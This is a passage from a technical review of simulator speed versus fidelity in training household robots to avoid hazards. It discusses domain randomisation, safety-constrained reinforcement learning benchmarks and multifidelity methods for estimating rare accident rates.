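A developer who can't make a simulator accurate can try to make the policy tolerate its errors. Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings, such as friction, mass, lighting or camera position, during training. If ξ stands for the settings and J(π, ξ) for the score of policy π under them, training aims to

maximise E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from a range p

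In domain randomization, the developer chooses the distribution p of simulator settings and hopes that it includes real-world conditions. According to He and Xu, the visual version of this method began with Tobin and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network on simulated images with random textures and lighting. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

Suppose the kitchen robot pushes the tissue box across the worktop and lets go while the box is moving at 0.6 metres per second. The box slides a further v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. This is 3.7 cm if μ is 0.5 and 9.2 cm if μ is 0.2. A robot trained only with μ = 0.5 might learn to let go 4 cm from a flame. If training covers values of μ from 0.2 to 0.8, the robot has to let go further away or push more slowly. This makes it safer on a slippery worktop but slower than necessary on most others.

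He and Xu call this conservatism a risk of randomisation. A policy can avoid some of it by estimating the conditions as it works. In one of their examples, a walking robot from 2021 used its recent movements to adapt to its surroundings within a fraction of a second. The kitchen robot could likewise detect at the start of a push how easily the box slides. Adapting this way doesn't help if there is no sign of danger before the accident.

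An average over settings can also hide poor results in the worst settings, just as an average over episodes can hide rare fires. EPOpt, a method from 2017, therefore trains on the settings where the policy does worst. He and Xu consider this useful when the real conditions are unknown and failure would have serious consequences, and wasteful otherwise. Many household hazards involve both unknown conditions and serious consequences.

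Randomising a simulation can matter more than making it realistic. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, the average success rate on real robots was 7% without randomisation. Varying the height of the table by up to 3 cm raised it to 27%, while varying the background textures raised it to only 15%. Varying five factors together raised it to 38%. A fast simulator can make most of these changes with little extra computation.

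But randomisation only varies settings that the simulator already has. Tan and colleagues found in 2018 that randomisation alone was not enough to make a four-legged robot walk on hardware. They first had to improve the simulator's model of the robot's motors. Similarly, trying many friction values may not help if the simulator calculates contact incorrectly.

### Training in several simulators at once

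Simulators also differ in how they calculate contact, as *GPUSimBench* showed when seven of them scattered the same block of cubes differently. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, use these differences by training one policy in several simulators at the same time. If simulator i moves from state s to state s′ after action a with probability Tᵢ, the policy in effect trains on the mixture

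T(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Tᵢ(s′ | s, a)

where wᵢ is the weight of each simulator. If one simulator makes the floor too slippery and another makes it too rough, the policy has to cope with both.

The researchers trained a humanoid robot to copy 14 human movements and found that policies can overfit strongly to the simulator they were trained in. Policies trained in Isaac Gym succeeded every time there but only 32% of the time in Isaac Sim. Policies trained in Genesis succeeded every time in Genesis but only 4% of the time in Isaac Gym.

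Lei and colleagues then tested the policies in MuJoCo, a simulator that none of the policies had been trained in. Policies trained only in Isaac Sim, Genesis or Isaac Gym succeeded 4%, 12% and 50% of the time respectively, and policies trained in all three succeeded 56% of the time. The researchers emphasise the gain of 52.8 percentage points over Isaac Sim, but the gain over Isaac Gym was only 6.4 points. Training in all three is therefore most useful when a developer doesn't know in advance which simulator will work best.

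Evidence from real robots is much more limited. Lei and colleagues report that every policy they deployed on a real Unitree G1 humanoid worked without further training, but they give no success rates and do not compare these policies with ones trained in a single simulator.

They also offer a proof that the mixture has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single simulator. The proof assumes that reality is closer to some mixture of the simulators than to any one of them. This is plausible for friction, which one simulator may overestimate and another underestimate. Mixing does not help with an error that all the simulators share, such as leaving out heat.

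Each training round also can't finish until the slowest simulator does. One round took 5.0 seconds with all three, compared with 4.7 for Genesis alone and 2.1 for Isaac Gym alone. Adding OmniGibson could slow every round considerably, which is a reason to use fast and detailed simulators in separate stages instead.

### Movement, contact and cloth

The results are more consistent when grouped by the robot's task. Spot and the fish both moved freely, and for both, another component handled the difficult physics. Spot's manufacturer had already solved walking, and the rhythm generator kept the fish within the range where its water model had been tested. For tasks like these, extra detail can slow training and add errors without teaching the policy anything it needs.

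Physics matters more when the robot has to handle objects. The results of Jin and colleagues show this most clearly when split by task.

| Task | Normal physics | Distorted physics | Medium rendering, normal physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two bowls | 63% | 59% | 55% |
| Press a bell | 50% | 40% | 46% |
| Place a cup on a coaster | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| Pick up two bottles | 24% | 12% | 19% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 12% | 3% | 8% |

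Distorted physics halved success with the bottles and cut it by about three quarters with the hammer. It reduced success more than medium rendering did in those two tasks, but less in the tasks with the cup and the bowls. Lifting bottles and swinging a hammer probably depend more on weight and grip. However, these were also the two hardest tasks, so other kinds of error might affect them strongly too.

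According to He and Xu, the sim-to-real gap is widest for soft materials, because cloth can fold in a vast number of ways and a camera can't show how stiff it is. In a 2018 experiment they describe, a robot trained in simulation succeeded about 90% of the time at its easiest cloth task but only about 40% of the time at diagonal folding, even though the simulation randomised images and physics.

A simulator that models cloth can still do so very inaccurately. *FabricBench* (2026) recorded a real two-armed robot handling a T-shirt and replayed the same movements 45 times in each of several simulators.

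| Simulator | Grasped | Held | Released | Became unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Sim, particle cloth | 3 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Newton VBD, 1,440 updates per second | 30 | 27 | 0 | 39 |
| Newton VBD, 2,880 updates per second | 39 | 39 | 0 | 12 |
| Newton Style3D | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Newton Style3D with *FabricBench*'s contact model | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |

In Isaac Sim, the cloth almost always slipped out of the gripper. In another Newton setup, the cloth stuck to the gripper and never came off. Replacing the contact model solved this, while halving or doubling the cloth's stiffness and weight had little effect on grasping and folding. Randomising stiffness and weight would therefore not have corrected the error.

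*SimWeaver* (2026) also reports that every grasp failed with Isaac Sim's particle cloth. Both papers promote their own simulators, and other settings might give better results. Still, OmniGibson also uses particle cloth in Isaac Sim, so it could have similar problems. A robot trained there might never practise pulling a tea towel away from a lit burner unless a grasping aid holds the towel for it.

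Simulating cloth more accurately does not have to be much slower. *Enabling Robust Cloth Manipulation via Inference-Time Simulator-in-the-Loop Refinement* (2026) used several simulators to plan the same cloth task. Isaac Sim was 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast per step as a simulator called FLASH, but the planner succeeded 95 to 100% of the time with FLASH and less than 60% of the time with Isaac Sim. For hazards that involve cloth, Isaac Sim's extra speed would not make up for its lower success rate.

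### What success rates leave out

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether the robot completed its task. Only Truong and colleagues counted anything close to harm, and the near-collisions they counted were common. If a hob is lit in one episode out of 10,000, a policy that starts a fire whenever the hob is lit loses only 0.01 percentage points of overall success. There is also an 86% chance that 1,560 ordinary trials would include no lit hobs. A more detailed simulator could therefore make a robot much safer, or a simpler one could make it more dangerous, without any visible effect in experiments like these.

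Success rates also don't show whether a simulator's errors make its world safer or more dangerous than the real one, which matters when training a robot to be cautious. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) describes an error of the first kind in Habitat, where a robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Some policies learned to cut corners by sliding, but a real robot's bump sensors stop it on contact.

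The researchers tested nine policies in a real room and in a simulated copy of it. Almost all did well in simulation, but their success in the real room varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. When the researchers retested the same policies in simulation with sliding switched off, the correlation rose to 0.844. Switching off sliding made the simulated test a better predictor of real success, but this doesn't show that training without sliding produces better robots. One camera-based policy trained with sliding did better in the real room than two trained without it, although the policies were also trained with different amounts of random motion error.

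Other errors make the simulated world more dangerous than the real one, and the caution a robot learns from them may not protect it from real hazards. Spot's simulated legs were unstable at speeds that the real robot handled easily, and its policies learned to move slowly. They still had more near-collisions with furniture than the policies trained without simulated legs.

A developer is more likely to notice this second kind of error. If a simulated box catches fire too easily, the robot will keep it far from the hob even when the burner is cold or the distance is safe, and the developer will see the wasted effort in a few ordinary trials. A robot trained with a box that catches fire too rarely will look quick and capable in those trials, and the developer may not discover the mistake until something burns. So when engineers cannot measure a value exactly, they could choose one from the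 dangerous end of the plausible range, such as a slightly more slippery worktop, and check how much this slows the robot down in everyday tasks.

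## What safety training of household robot policies has used and achieved

The robots in those experiments learned to complete tasks, but getting better at a task does not by itself make a robot safer. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), one group of policies had success rates between 43% and 82% on simulated household tasks, but nearly half of each policy's successful episodes were unsafe. A few studies have trained household policies specifically to avoid harm. They greatly reduced collisions using simulators with little more than rigid-body physics, but barely addressed hazards from heat and liquids.

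### Five kinds of danger

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-armed wheeled robot in AI2-THOR, a simulator that has rigid objects and object states but does not compute how liquids flow. The study drew on 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and 800,000 object models. In its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, the robot has to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn, within 600 steps. The robot sees through two cameras and chooses among 20 actions, such as rolling 20 cm or extending the arm 2 cm. Picking up is a single action, so the robot cannot learn how firmly to hold a glass.

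The simulator checks for five kinds of danger:

| Danger | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a spot where little of the nearby floor is reachable |
| Blind spot | It hits something that it saw earlier but cannot see now |
| Fragile collection | It touches and disturbs an object in a dense cluster |
| Critical point | It disturbs an object that was close to falling |
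| Dangerous equipment | It touches and disturbs an object on a list of dangerous items, such as a handsaw |

The simulator finds objects that are close to falling by giving each one a tiny push, recording which ones move and then putting everything back. All five checks need only positions, contacts and a record of what the cameras have seen, so a fast rigid-body simulator could run them too.

The definition of dangerous equipment mentions lit hobs, but the published procedure doesn't check whether an appliance is on. A robot trained with this procedure could learn to avoid hobs, but not to tell whether they are lit.

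### A limit on violations

The researchers started with SPOC, a policy that had learned by imitating simulated demonstrations. They trained it further with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, counting every violation equally. They set the limit at a fifth of the violations that the policy reached when trained on the task reward alone. For finding objects, the limit was 2.32 violations per episode. Training took 15 million steps for finding or picking up objects and 25 million for fetching them, with 32 copies of the environment on eight GPUs.

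Each cell below gives the success rate and the average number of violations per episode.

| Training | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| Task reward only | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Cost limit | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the limit cut total violations across the three tasks by 83.58% compared with training on the task reward alone. Fetching accounts for two thirds of that reduction. Another table in the paper gives 8.98 violations for fetching instead of 8.08, which would make the total reduction 82%. Success rose by 2 to 4 percentage points, so the robot did not become safer by doing less.

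Eight violations per fetching episode is still a lot. The limit for that task was about 8.7, so training put little pressure on the robot to reduce violations further. The researchers derived the limit from an unsafe robot's behaviour, so meeting it shows only that the new robot is much safer than the old one.

In scenes where unfamiliar goals and instructions made success nearly impossible, the safety-trained robot averaged 2.2 violations, compared with 72 for the robot trained on the task reward alone. The safety-trained robot typically explored for a while and then stopped.

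### Mostly fewer collisions

The overall cost hides large differences between the five dangers. Zhang and colleagues break it down as follows, in violations per episode.

| Danger | Imitation only | Task reward only | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
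| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |

Corners and blind spots accounted for 94% of the original policy's cost and 97% of the improvement over training on the task reward alone. Violations involving dangerous equipment, the category closest to the lit hob, were three times as common with the cost limit as without it. If these averages come from 200 test episodes, as the benchmark's test set suggests, there were 13 violations with the limit and 4 without, a difference that one or two bad episodes could explain.

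Still, the method gives the robot little reason to take special care around dangerous equipment. During training, the researchers add the five costs and apply one limit to the sum. A robot could touch a dangerous object twice in every episode and stay within a limit of 2.32 if it avoided everything else. Their formal definition of the problem allows a separate limit for each danger, and a much lower limit for dangerous equipment would rule out this behavior.

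Common dangers also provide far more examples to learn from. When the robot was learning to find objects, its cost usually fell below the limit within about a million steps, or some 1,700 full-length episodes. At the original policy's rates, those episodes would contain about 21,000 corner and blind-spot violations but only about 360 involving dangerous equipment. Even the equipment violations initially occurred about once in five episodes, so the study doesn't test how a robot learns about a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 episodes.

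Another experiment suggests that placing hazards deliberately helps. When the researchers trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the five dangers, it later averaged 5.0 violations instead of 1.9 and succeeded 64.5% of the time instead of 86.5%. Having fewer rooms to explore in training may also explain part of the difference.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to suggest new safety rules, such as not bumping into electrical appliances, and the trained robot rarely broke these either. However, the five original rules already covered 95 to 100% of the violations of the new rules, so the result is little evidence of how the robot would handle different kinds of danger.

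The only test outside simulation was a demonstration on a real robot with two arms and multi-fingered hands. The robot picked up objects and avoided obstacles much as its simulated version had. A separate program converted the camera images into object positions, which made the robot's task easier. The paper gives no accident rate and no comparison with a policy that had not learned to avoid harm.

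### Penalties only near danger

With a cost limit, the penalty influences every update, including those from situations with no danger nearby. To avoid this side effect, *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe.

Their method uses a safety margin ℓ, which is positive in a safe state and negative once the robot has violated a constraint. The value of a state s is the lowest margin still to come, assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible from there:

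V(s) = max over π of min over t of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)

Here γ is slightly below 1, which gives later events less weight. If V(s) is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a violation. For example, a kitchen robot that swings a tissue box towards a flame too fast to stop is in such a state before the box touches the flame.

A safety critic learns this value for each combination of camera image and action. Training then proceeds as follows.

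1. The policy acts for a while, and the algorithm stores what happened.
2. The critic trains on stored experience, so it can learn from an unsafe moment many times.
3. The critic rates the policy's action in each situation.
4. If the rating is above a threshold, the update uses only the task reward.
5. If it is not, the update ignores the reward and moves the policy towards actions with a higher safety rating.

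Tayal and Nambi tested the method on the Safety-CHORES tasks for finding and fetching, with the same number of training steps as Zhang and colleagues. They count an episode as a success only if it contains no violations, so their success rates are lower than those in the earlier table.

| Method | Find: success, violations | Fetch: success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 59%, 1.82 | 34%, 8.98 |
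| Safety critic | 68%, 1.44 | 49%, 5.50 |

Violations fell by 21% on the finding task and 39% on the fetching task. The finding result is less certain, since the safety critic's cost had a standard deviation of 0.23 across three training runs. The paper's headline figure is an average reduction of 57% over five environments, but the costs it prints give an average of 47%, or 55% if one sums the costs before calculating the reduction. The reductions were largest in the three environments outside Safety-CHORES, all simple obstacle courses.

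The margin ℓ comes from a vision-language model rather than the simulator. The model scores each camera image on five scales, one of which covers sharp items, hot surfaces and electrical equipment. The researchers calibrate the weighted total to predict whether anything unsafe happened during the episode. In principle, this could account for hazards that the simulator cannot compute, such as a burner hot enough to start a fire.

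The scores were very noisy. They achieved 0.548 at separating images from safe and unsafe episodes, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, partly because most images from an unsafe episode look harmless. When Tayal and Nambi used a plain collision signal from the simulator instead, the robot did almost as well at finding objects, with 65% success and 1.60 violations. At fetching, it succeeded more often (60%) but had more violations (7.14). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from applying the penalty selectively, and these results do not show that the robot learned to avoid hot surfaces.

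All the tests took place in simulation. Tayal and Nambi also acknowledge that the critic can learn where danger begins only in situations the robot visits. If unsafe events are very rare, developers have to set the threshold by hand.

### How slow the training was

Training on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs took about 50 hours for 15 million steps and 85 hours for 25 million. That is roughly 80 steps per second including learning, while the CRAX benchmark reached up to a million steps per second with simple robots on one graphics card. The 50-hour run covers at least 25,000 episodes, so a robot would meet a hazard that occurs by chance in 1 of every 10,000 episodes about two or three times.

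A faster simulator might not have helped much. Tayal and Nambi also trained a robot arm to reach past a single cylinder in MuJoCo. MuJoCo can simulate such a scene very quickly, but the training ran at only about 170 steps per second. The arm's policy, OpenVLA-OFT, contains a large language model, so running and updating the policy probably took most of the time.

### Learning from safe demonstrations

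*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained VLAs to imitate demonstrations, without any trial and error. It used the tabletop simulator LIBERO, as LBJ-Bench does, and placed obstacles, moving objects and simulated human hands in the robot's way. A person marked a few key positions for each task, and a motion planner computed collision-free paths between them. People then checked the results, which left 19,664 demonstrations. Training π0.5 on them took 30,000 updates with 256 samples each.

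During testing, any forbidden contact or excessive gripper force ended the episode as a failure. The last two rows below come from tasks in which the robot had to reach around a human hand in a pose that the demonstrations did not include.

| Training | Collisions, π0.5 | Collisions, OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None for these tasks | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| Demonstrations without obstacles | 60.3% | 64.0% |
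| 50 safe demonstrations per task | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| 500 safe demonstrations per task | 10.0% | 11.7% |

The comparison is approximate because the paper does not state which tasks the first two rows cover, but the drop is too large for that to matter much. Going from 50 to 500 demonstrations helped far less. For π0.5, the difference is about 19 collisions against 15 in 150 trials, which could be chance.

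With 500 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of these episodes. Many of the other episodes failed harmlessly because the robot hesitated, got stuck or picked up the wrong object. When the researchers removed the obstacles from one set of tasks, the robot moved straight to its target, so it had not simply memorised detours.

The demonstrations contain no accidents, so the robot is never trained on what happens after a mistake. Cui and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the simulator's approximate modeling of contact, friction and soft materials. They tested whether models refuse instructions with dangerous consequences, but left those instructions out of the training data.

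The researchers' one test on a real robot does not show that the training worked there. A robot running the VLA π0 had to move a bowl past a fragile bottle and onto a plate, and it knocked the bottle over. It avoided the bottle only after the researchers added a filter that adjusts planned movements to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. *VLSA* (2025) argues for such filters on the grounds that reinforcement learning alone usually treats safety as a preference instead of a strict rule.

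### Heat, liquids and slow dangers

The table compares the three training studies. For Tayal and Nambi, it covers only the household tasks.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Tayal and Nambi | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | AI2-THOR | AI2-THOR | LIBERO |
| Training | 15–25 million steps | 15–25 million steps | 19,664 demonstrations |
| Throughput with learning | Not reported | About 80 steps per second | Not applicable |
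| Hazards trained | Collisions, disturbed objects, contact with listed items | The same five dangers, scored from images | Collisions, excessive force |
| Hazards placed deliberately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heat or flowing liquid | No | Only as a judgement from images | No |
| Real robot | Demonstration without accident rates | None | One task, made safe by a filter |

None of the three has high throughput or broad hazard coverage. Their robots learned to keep their distance and to leave objects outside the task alone. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains VLAs in a learned video model instead of a physics engine, also uses collision risk as its cost.

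Dangers that develop slowly are missing as well, such as a pot that boils dry or a tap left running until the kitchen floods. Even if the simulator included them, the training methods would make them hard to learn to avoid. Zhang and colleagues reduce the weight of future harm by 1% per step, so harm that appears 500 steps after a mistake counts for less than 1% as much as immediate harm.

At least one project outside the home has trained robots with simulated liquids. *SafeLab* simulates fluids for laboratory robots, where a small error in tilt can cause a spill. Reinforcement learning added small corrections to an existing policy and raised the share of safe, successful episodes in simulation by up to 43 percentage points. When the researchers replayed 50 movement sequences on real equipment, the outcome matched the simulator's prediction in 43 of them (86%). This is encouraging for simulated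 spills, but the real robot followed fixed movements and could not react to what it saw. The seven mismatches would also be more serious if they were accidents that the simulator had missed.

OmniGibson could simulate heat and liquids for household training, but safety researchers have mainly used it for testing. *IS-Bench*, for example, tests planners in 161 scenarios with 388 risks in total.

### The missing comparison

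No published study appears to have trained the same safety task in both a fast and a detailed simulator. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether speed or detail matters more. Truong and colleagues came closest when they trained the Spot robot with and without simulated legs, but they trained it to reach goals, not to avoid harm, and the only hazard was furniture.

A useful comparison would give both simulators the same computing time and the same starting policy. In the kitchen, the fast simulator would use a hand-written rule for a lit burner, while the detailed one would compute heat and let fires spread. The researchers would then test both trained policies on hobs that neither had seen, some lit, some cold and some recently switched off, ideally with a real robot and a harmless stand-in for the flame. They would need to count both the fires and the times each policy avoided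 a safe hob.

Computing time is probably not the main obstacle. At the speed OmniGibson probably reached after RLinf's improvements, 15 million steps would take about 14 hours, not counting policy updates. Tayal and Nambi's runs took two to four days in a simulator that does not compute fire or flowing water.

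## Using fast and detailed simulation together

A developer who cannot tell whether speed or detail matters more can use both. They can use the fast simulator to begin training, search for accidents or make a safety estimate more precise, and then use the detailed one to correct or check the result. Another option is to replace the physics engine with a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will see. Each approach has trouble with hazards that the faster model leaves out.

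### Learning in a simple model first

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) give another reason to start simple, besides speed. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, they argue that a realistic robot model can make learning itself harder. They work with Apollo, a large humanoid robot from Apptronik. Reinforcement learning begins with random movements, and a heavy robot needs stiff joint control to hold itself up, so these movements quickly demand more torque than its motors can supply. By their estimate, a robot c times as large in every dimension needs c⁴ times the stiffness but has only c³ times the torque, so doubling a robot's size doubles the stiffness it needs relative to its available torque.

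They taught Apollo to walk in two stages:

1. They built a simplified Apollo in Isaac Lab, with softer joint control and no joint friction, control delay or limits on torque and speed.
2. They trained a walking policy there with PPO. At the same time, they trained a second network, the forward model, to predict the robot's next pose and foot contacts.
3. They switched to a full model of Apollo in MuJoCo, which they had checked extensively against the real robot.
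4. They trained a new policy in MuJoCo and rewarded it for matching the poses that the forward model predicted.
5. They ran the new policy on the real robot without further training.

The second policy copies poses because the two models need different motor commands to produce the same movement. Morgenstein and colleagues report that the transfer to hardware worked, but they give no success rates or training times. They also don't compare the policy with one trained only in MuJoCo, so the case study shows that the method can work but not that it is better.

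The method could teach a kitchen robot unsafe movements as well as useful ones. If the first simulator doesn't model heat, its policy will put the tissue box on a lit burner, and the second policy will earn reward for copying that movement. The penalty for fire would have to outweigh that reward. If the first stage instead includes a hand-written rule for lit burners and the forward model receives the burner's state, the predicted poses could show the arm keeping the box off the burner.

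The second, detailed stage runs too slowly for a rare hazard to come up often by chance, so the developer would still have to light the hob deliberately. Otherwise this stage would hardly ever penalise the robot for forgetting the caution it learned in the first.

### Finding accidents fast and confirming them slowly

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to cause an accident using the most probable disturbances it can find. At each step before the accident, the adversary receives a reward of log P(a | s), the logarithm of the probability of its disturbance a in state s. These rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so a likely accident scores higher than an improbable one.

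*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) starts this search in a fast simulator. In the main scene, a car approaches a crossing at 40 km/h while a pedestrian steps into the road. The adversary controls the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's sensors.

1. The adversary learns to cause a collision in the fast simulator.
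2. The researchers replay its disturbances in the detailed simulator and record what happens, whether or not the car crashes.
3. The adversary trains in the detailed simulator from a point ten steps before the end of the recording, so it only has to find the last moments of an accident.
4. Whenever it finds a collision, the starting point moves four steps earlier.
5. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a collision, the algorithm rejects the accident as an error of the fast simulator.

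The researchers tried four kinds of difference between the simulators. The table gives the number of steps each search needed to find a collision.

| What the fast simulator simplified | Fast steps | Detailed steps after fast search | Detailed steps without fast search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
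| No filtering of noisy sensor readings | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The fast search reduced the number of detailed steps to between 5% and 44% of the original. But in the third case it used 112,000 fast steps to save 26,200 detailed ones, so it saves time only if a fast step takes less than about a quarter as long as a detailed one. Reusing the adversary's trained network as well reduced the detailed steps in that case to 2,750, although in other trials reusing it stopped the search from finding any accident.

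The researchers also tried NVIDIA's DriveSim, a detailed industrial simulator. The search needed 4,060 detailed steps, which took ten hours. At that pace, the 44,800 steps of an ordinary search would take four and a half days.

This method can confirm or reject accidents found in the fast simulator, but it may miss those with no close equivalent there. In a kitchen, the adversary could find a jar that falls onto the hob, and the detailed simulator could show whether a fire follows. The adversary would be unlikely to find a fire that starts because a hot pan is too close to a towel, since nothing in the fast simulator would lead it to that scene.

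### Choosing a simulator for each test

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to choose the simulator for each test. They first ran 592 driving scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator. They then trained a classifier to predict, from settings such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, whether the two simulators' outcomes would agree. An evolutionary algorithm searches for dangerous scenarios by combining and altering the most dangerous ones found so far. Each new scenario runs in the fast simulator if the classifier's estimated probability of agreement is above 80%, and in the detailed one otherwise.

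The table shows the average number of failures per search, including only those that the detailed simulator confirmed. All methods in a column had the same amount of time. The third method uses a statistical model to predict results and runs the detailed simulator when the prediction is uncertain.

| Method | Pedestrian crossing | Car cutting in | Motorway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
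| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Detailed simulator and predicted results | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| Both simulators | 247 | 177 | 44 |

Searching with both simulators found 2.1 times as many failures as searching with the detailed one alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. The fast simulator alone found no confirmed failures in the cutting-in scenario across more than 3,600 tests from six searches. It was only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed simulator, so combining them might save more time in a kitchen, where the difference in speed can be much larger.

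The classifier seems to explain only part of the improvement that Sorokin and colleagues credit to it. In their control experiment, its advantage over choosing the simulator at random was 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other. If those runs are comparable with the main ones, random choice would have found about 36 failures in the lane-change scenario, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

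The classifier also missed some accidents. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios failed. Developers who use this method should run the same check.

### Combining two estimates

A search can show that a robot causes fires, but not how often. Koren and colleagues warn that their method could badly underestimate the total probability of failure because it favours accidents that also occur in the fast simulator. Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo avoids this bias by using the fast simulator only to correct for chance variation in a small test run in the detailed simulator.

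Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, give a general formula for any number of models. With two simulators it becomes

p̂ = F̄ₙ + β(Ḡ_N − Ḡₙ)

The developer runs n episodes in both simulators from the same starting states, then runs many more in the fast one to bring its total to N. F̄ₙ is the share of the n detailed episodes that end in a fire, Ḡₙ is the share in the matching fast episodes, and Ḡ_N is the share in all the fast episodes. If Ḡₙ is higher than Ḡ_N, the shared episodes were unusually dangerous by chance, and the formula lowers the estimate. The correction averages zero over many repetitions, so errors in the fast simulator do not bias the result.

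The best value of β is the covariance of the two verdicts divided by the variance of the fast one. The variance of the estimate is then

Var(p̂) = (Var(F)/n) × [1 − (1 − n/N)ρ²]

where ρ is the correlation between the two simulators' verdicts. As N grows, the term in square brackets approaches 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, the variance can fall to 19% of its original value, and with a correlation of 0.3 only to 91%.

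Suppose a developer lights the hob in every test episode and wants to know how often the robot starts a fire. Each simulator shows a fire in about 10% of episodes, and both show one in the same episode 8% of the time. The correlation is

ρ = (0.08 − 0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.78

and β is also about 0.78, because the two fire rates are equal. The developer runs 1,000 shared episodes and another 100,000 in the fast simulator. In the shared episodes, the detailed simulator shows fires in 10.8% and the fast one in 11.2%. Over all 101,000 fast episodes, the rate is 10.0%. The estimate is

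10.8% + 0.78 × (10.0% − 11.2%) ≈ 9.9%

The variance falls to 40% of its original value, which reduces the standard error from 0.95 to 0.60 percentage points. The detailed simulator alone would need about 2,500 episodes to reach the same precision.

How much time this saves depends on the fast simulator. At 1 million steps per second, 101,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. At MS-HAB's 4,109 steps per second, they take nearly seven hours. OmniGibson could probably run the extra 1,500 detailed episodes in about an hour and a half. With a fast simulator as slow as MS-HAB, the developer should therefore run far fewer fast episodes. A formula in *Multilevel and multifidelity uncertainty quantification for cardiovascular hemodynamics* (2019) gives between three and four extra fast episodes for each detailed one. Ignoring differences in hardware, that ratio would reduce the variance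 by about 30% for the same computing time.

### When the fast simulator adds nothing

If the fast simulator has no fire, G is always 0, so the correction is also 0 and the estimate is the detailed simulator's result. *Control Variate Polynomial Chaos* (2022) notes that variance does not fall when the correlation is zero. The developer has wasted computing time, but the missing hazard has not made the robot look safer.

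A fast simulator that covers some of the hazard helps roughly in proportion. Suppose it gives no false alarms and detects a share s of the fires that occur in the detailed simulator. If p is the true fire rate, then

ρ² = s(1 − p)/(1 − sp)

which is close to s when fires are rare. A hand-written rule that catches one fire in ten can therefore cut the variance by at most about 10%, even with unlimited fast episodes.

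Chaudhuri and Willcox stress that the correlation must be between the quantities the developer wants to estimate. Two simulators' results may differ by less than a centimetre on where the robot leaves a box, but still differ on whether the box touches the burner. A high correlation between positions would then be a misleading guide to how much the fast simulator can help.

The same method can combine simulated and real tests. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections. The data were 138 real drives, a simulated reconstruction of each, and 781 further simulated drives. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. Without simulation, the same precision would have required 807 real drives.

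Adding simulated tests barely helped with a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. The correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, so adding 400 simulated tests to 200 real ones reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a network to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training required 50 of the real tests, and the final variance was only about 6% below that of real tests alone. Both experiments estimate averages of continuous measurements, and the researchers leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

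For rare failures, Chaudhuri and Willcox also describe using the fast simulator to choose settings for the detailed one. The developer collects fast episodes that end in fires, fits a probability distribution to their settings and draws new settings from it for the detailed simulator. Importance weights then correct for the altered odds. The detailed runs could almost always miss a type of fire that the fast simulator doesn't produce, so it would be sensible to reserve some of them for ordinary episodes.

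These methods estimate how often accidents happen in the detailed simulator, so they inherit its errors. A precise estimate of 9.9% could still be far from the fire rate in a real kitchen.

### Replacing physics with predicted images

A world model is a neural network that predicts future camera images from current ones and the robot's planned movements. It learns from recordings, so nobody has to write equations for cloth or water. *SafeDojo* uses one to train VLAs to avoid collisions, in the following steps.

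1. The researchers record 1,500 episodes for each group of four tasks in a physics simulator. Half of them contain collisions.
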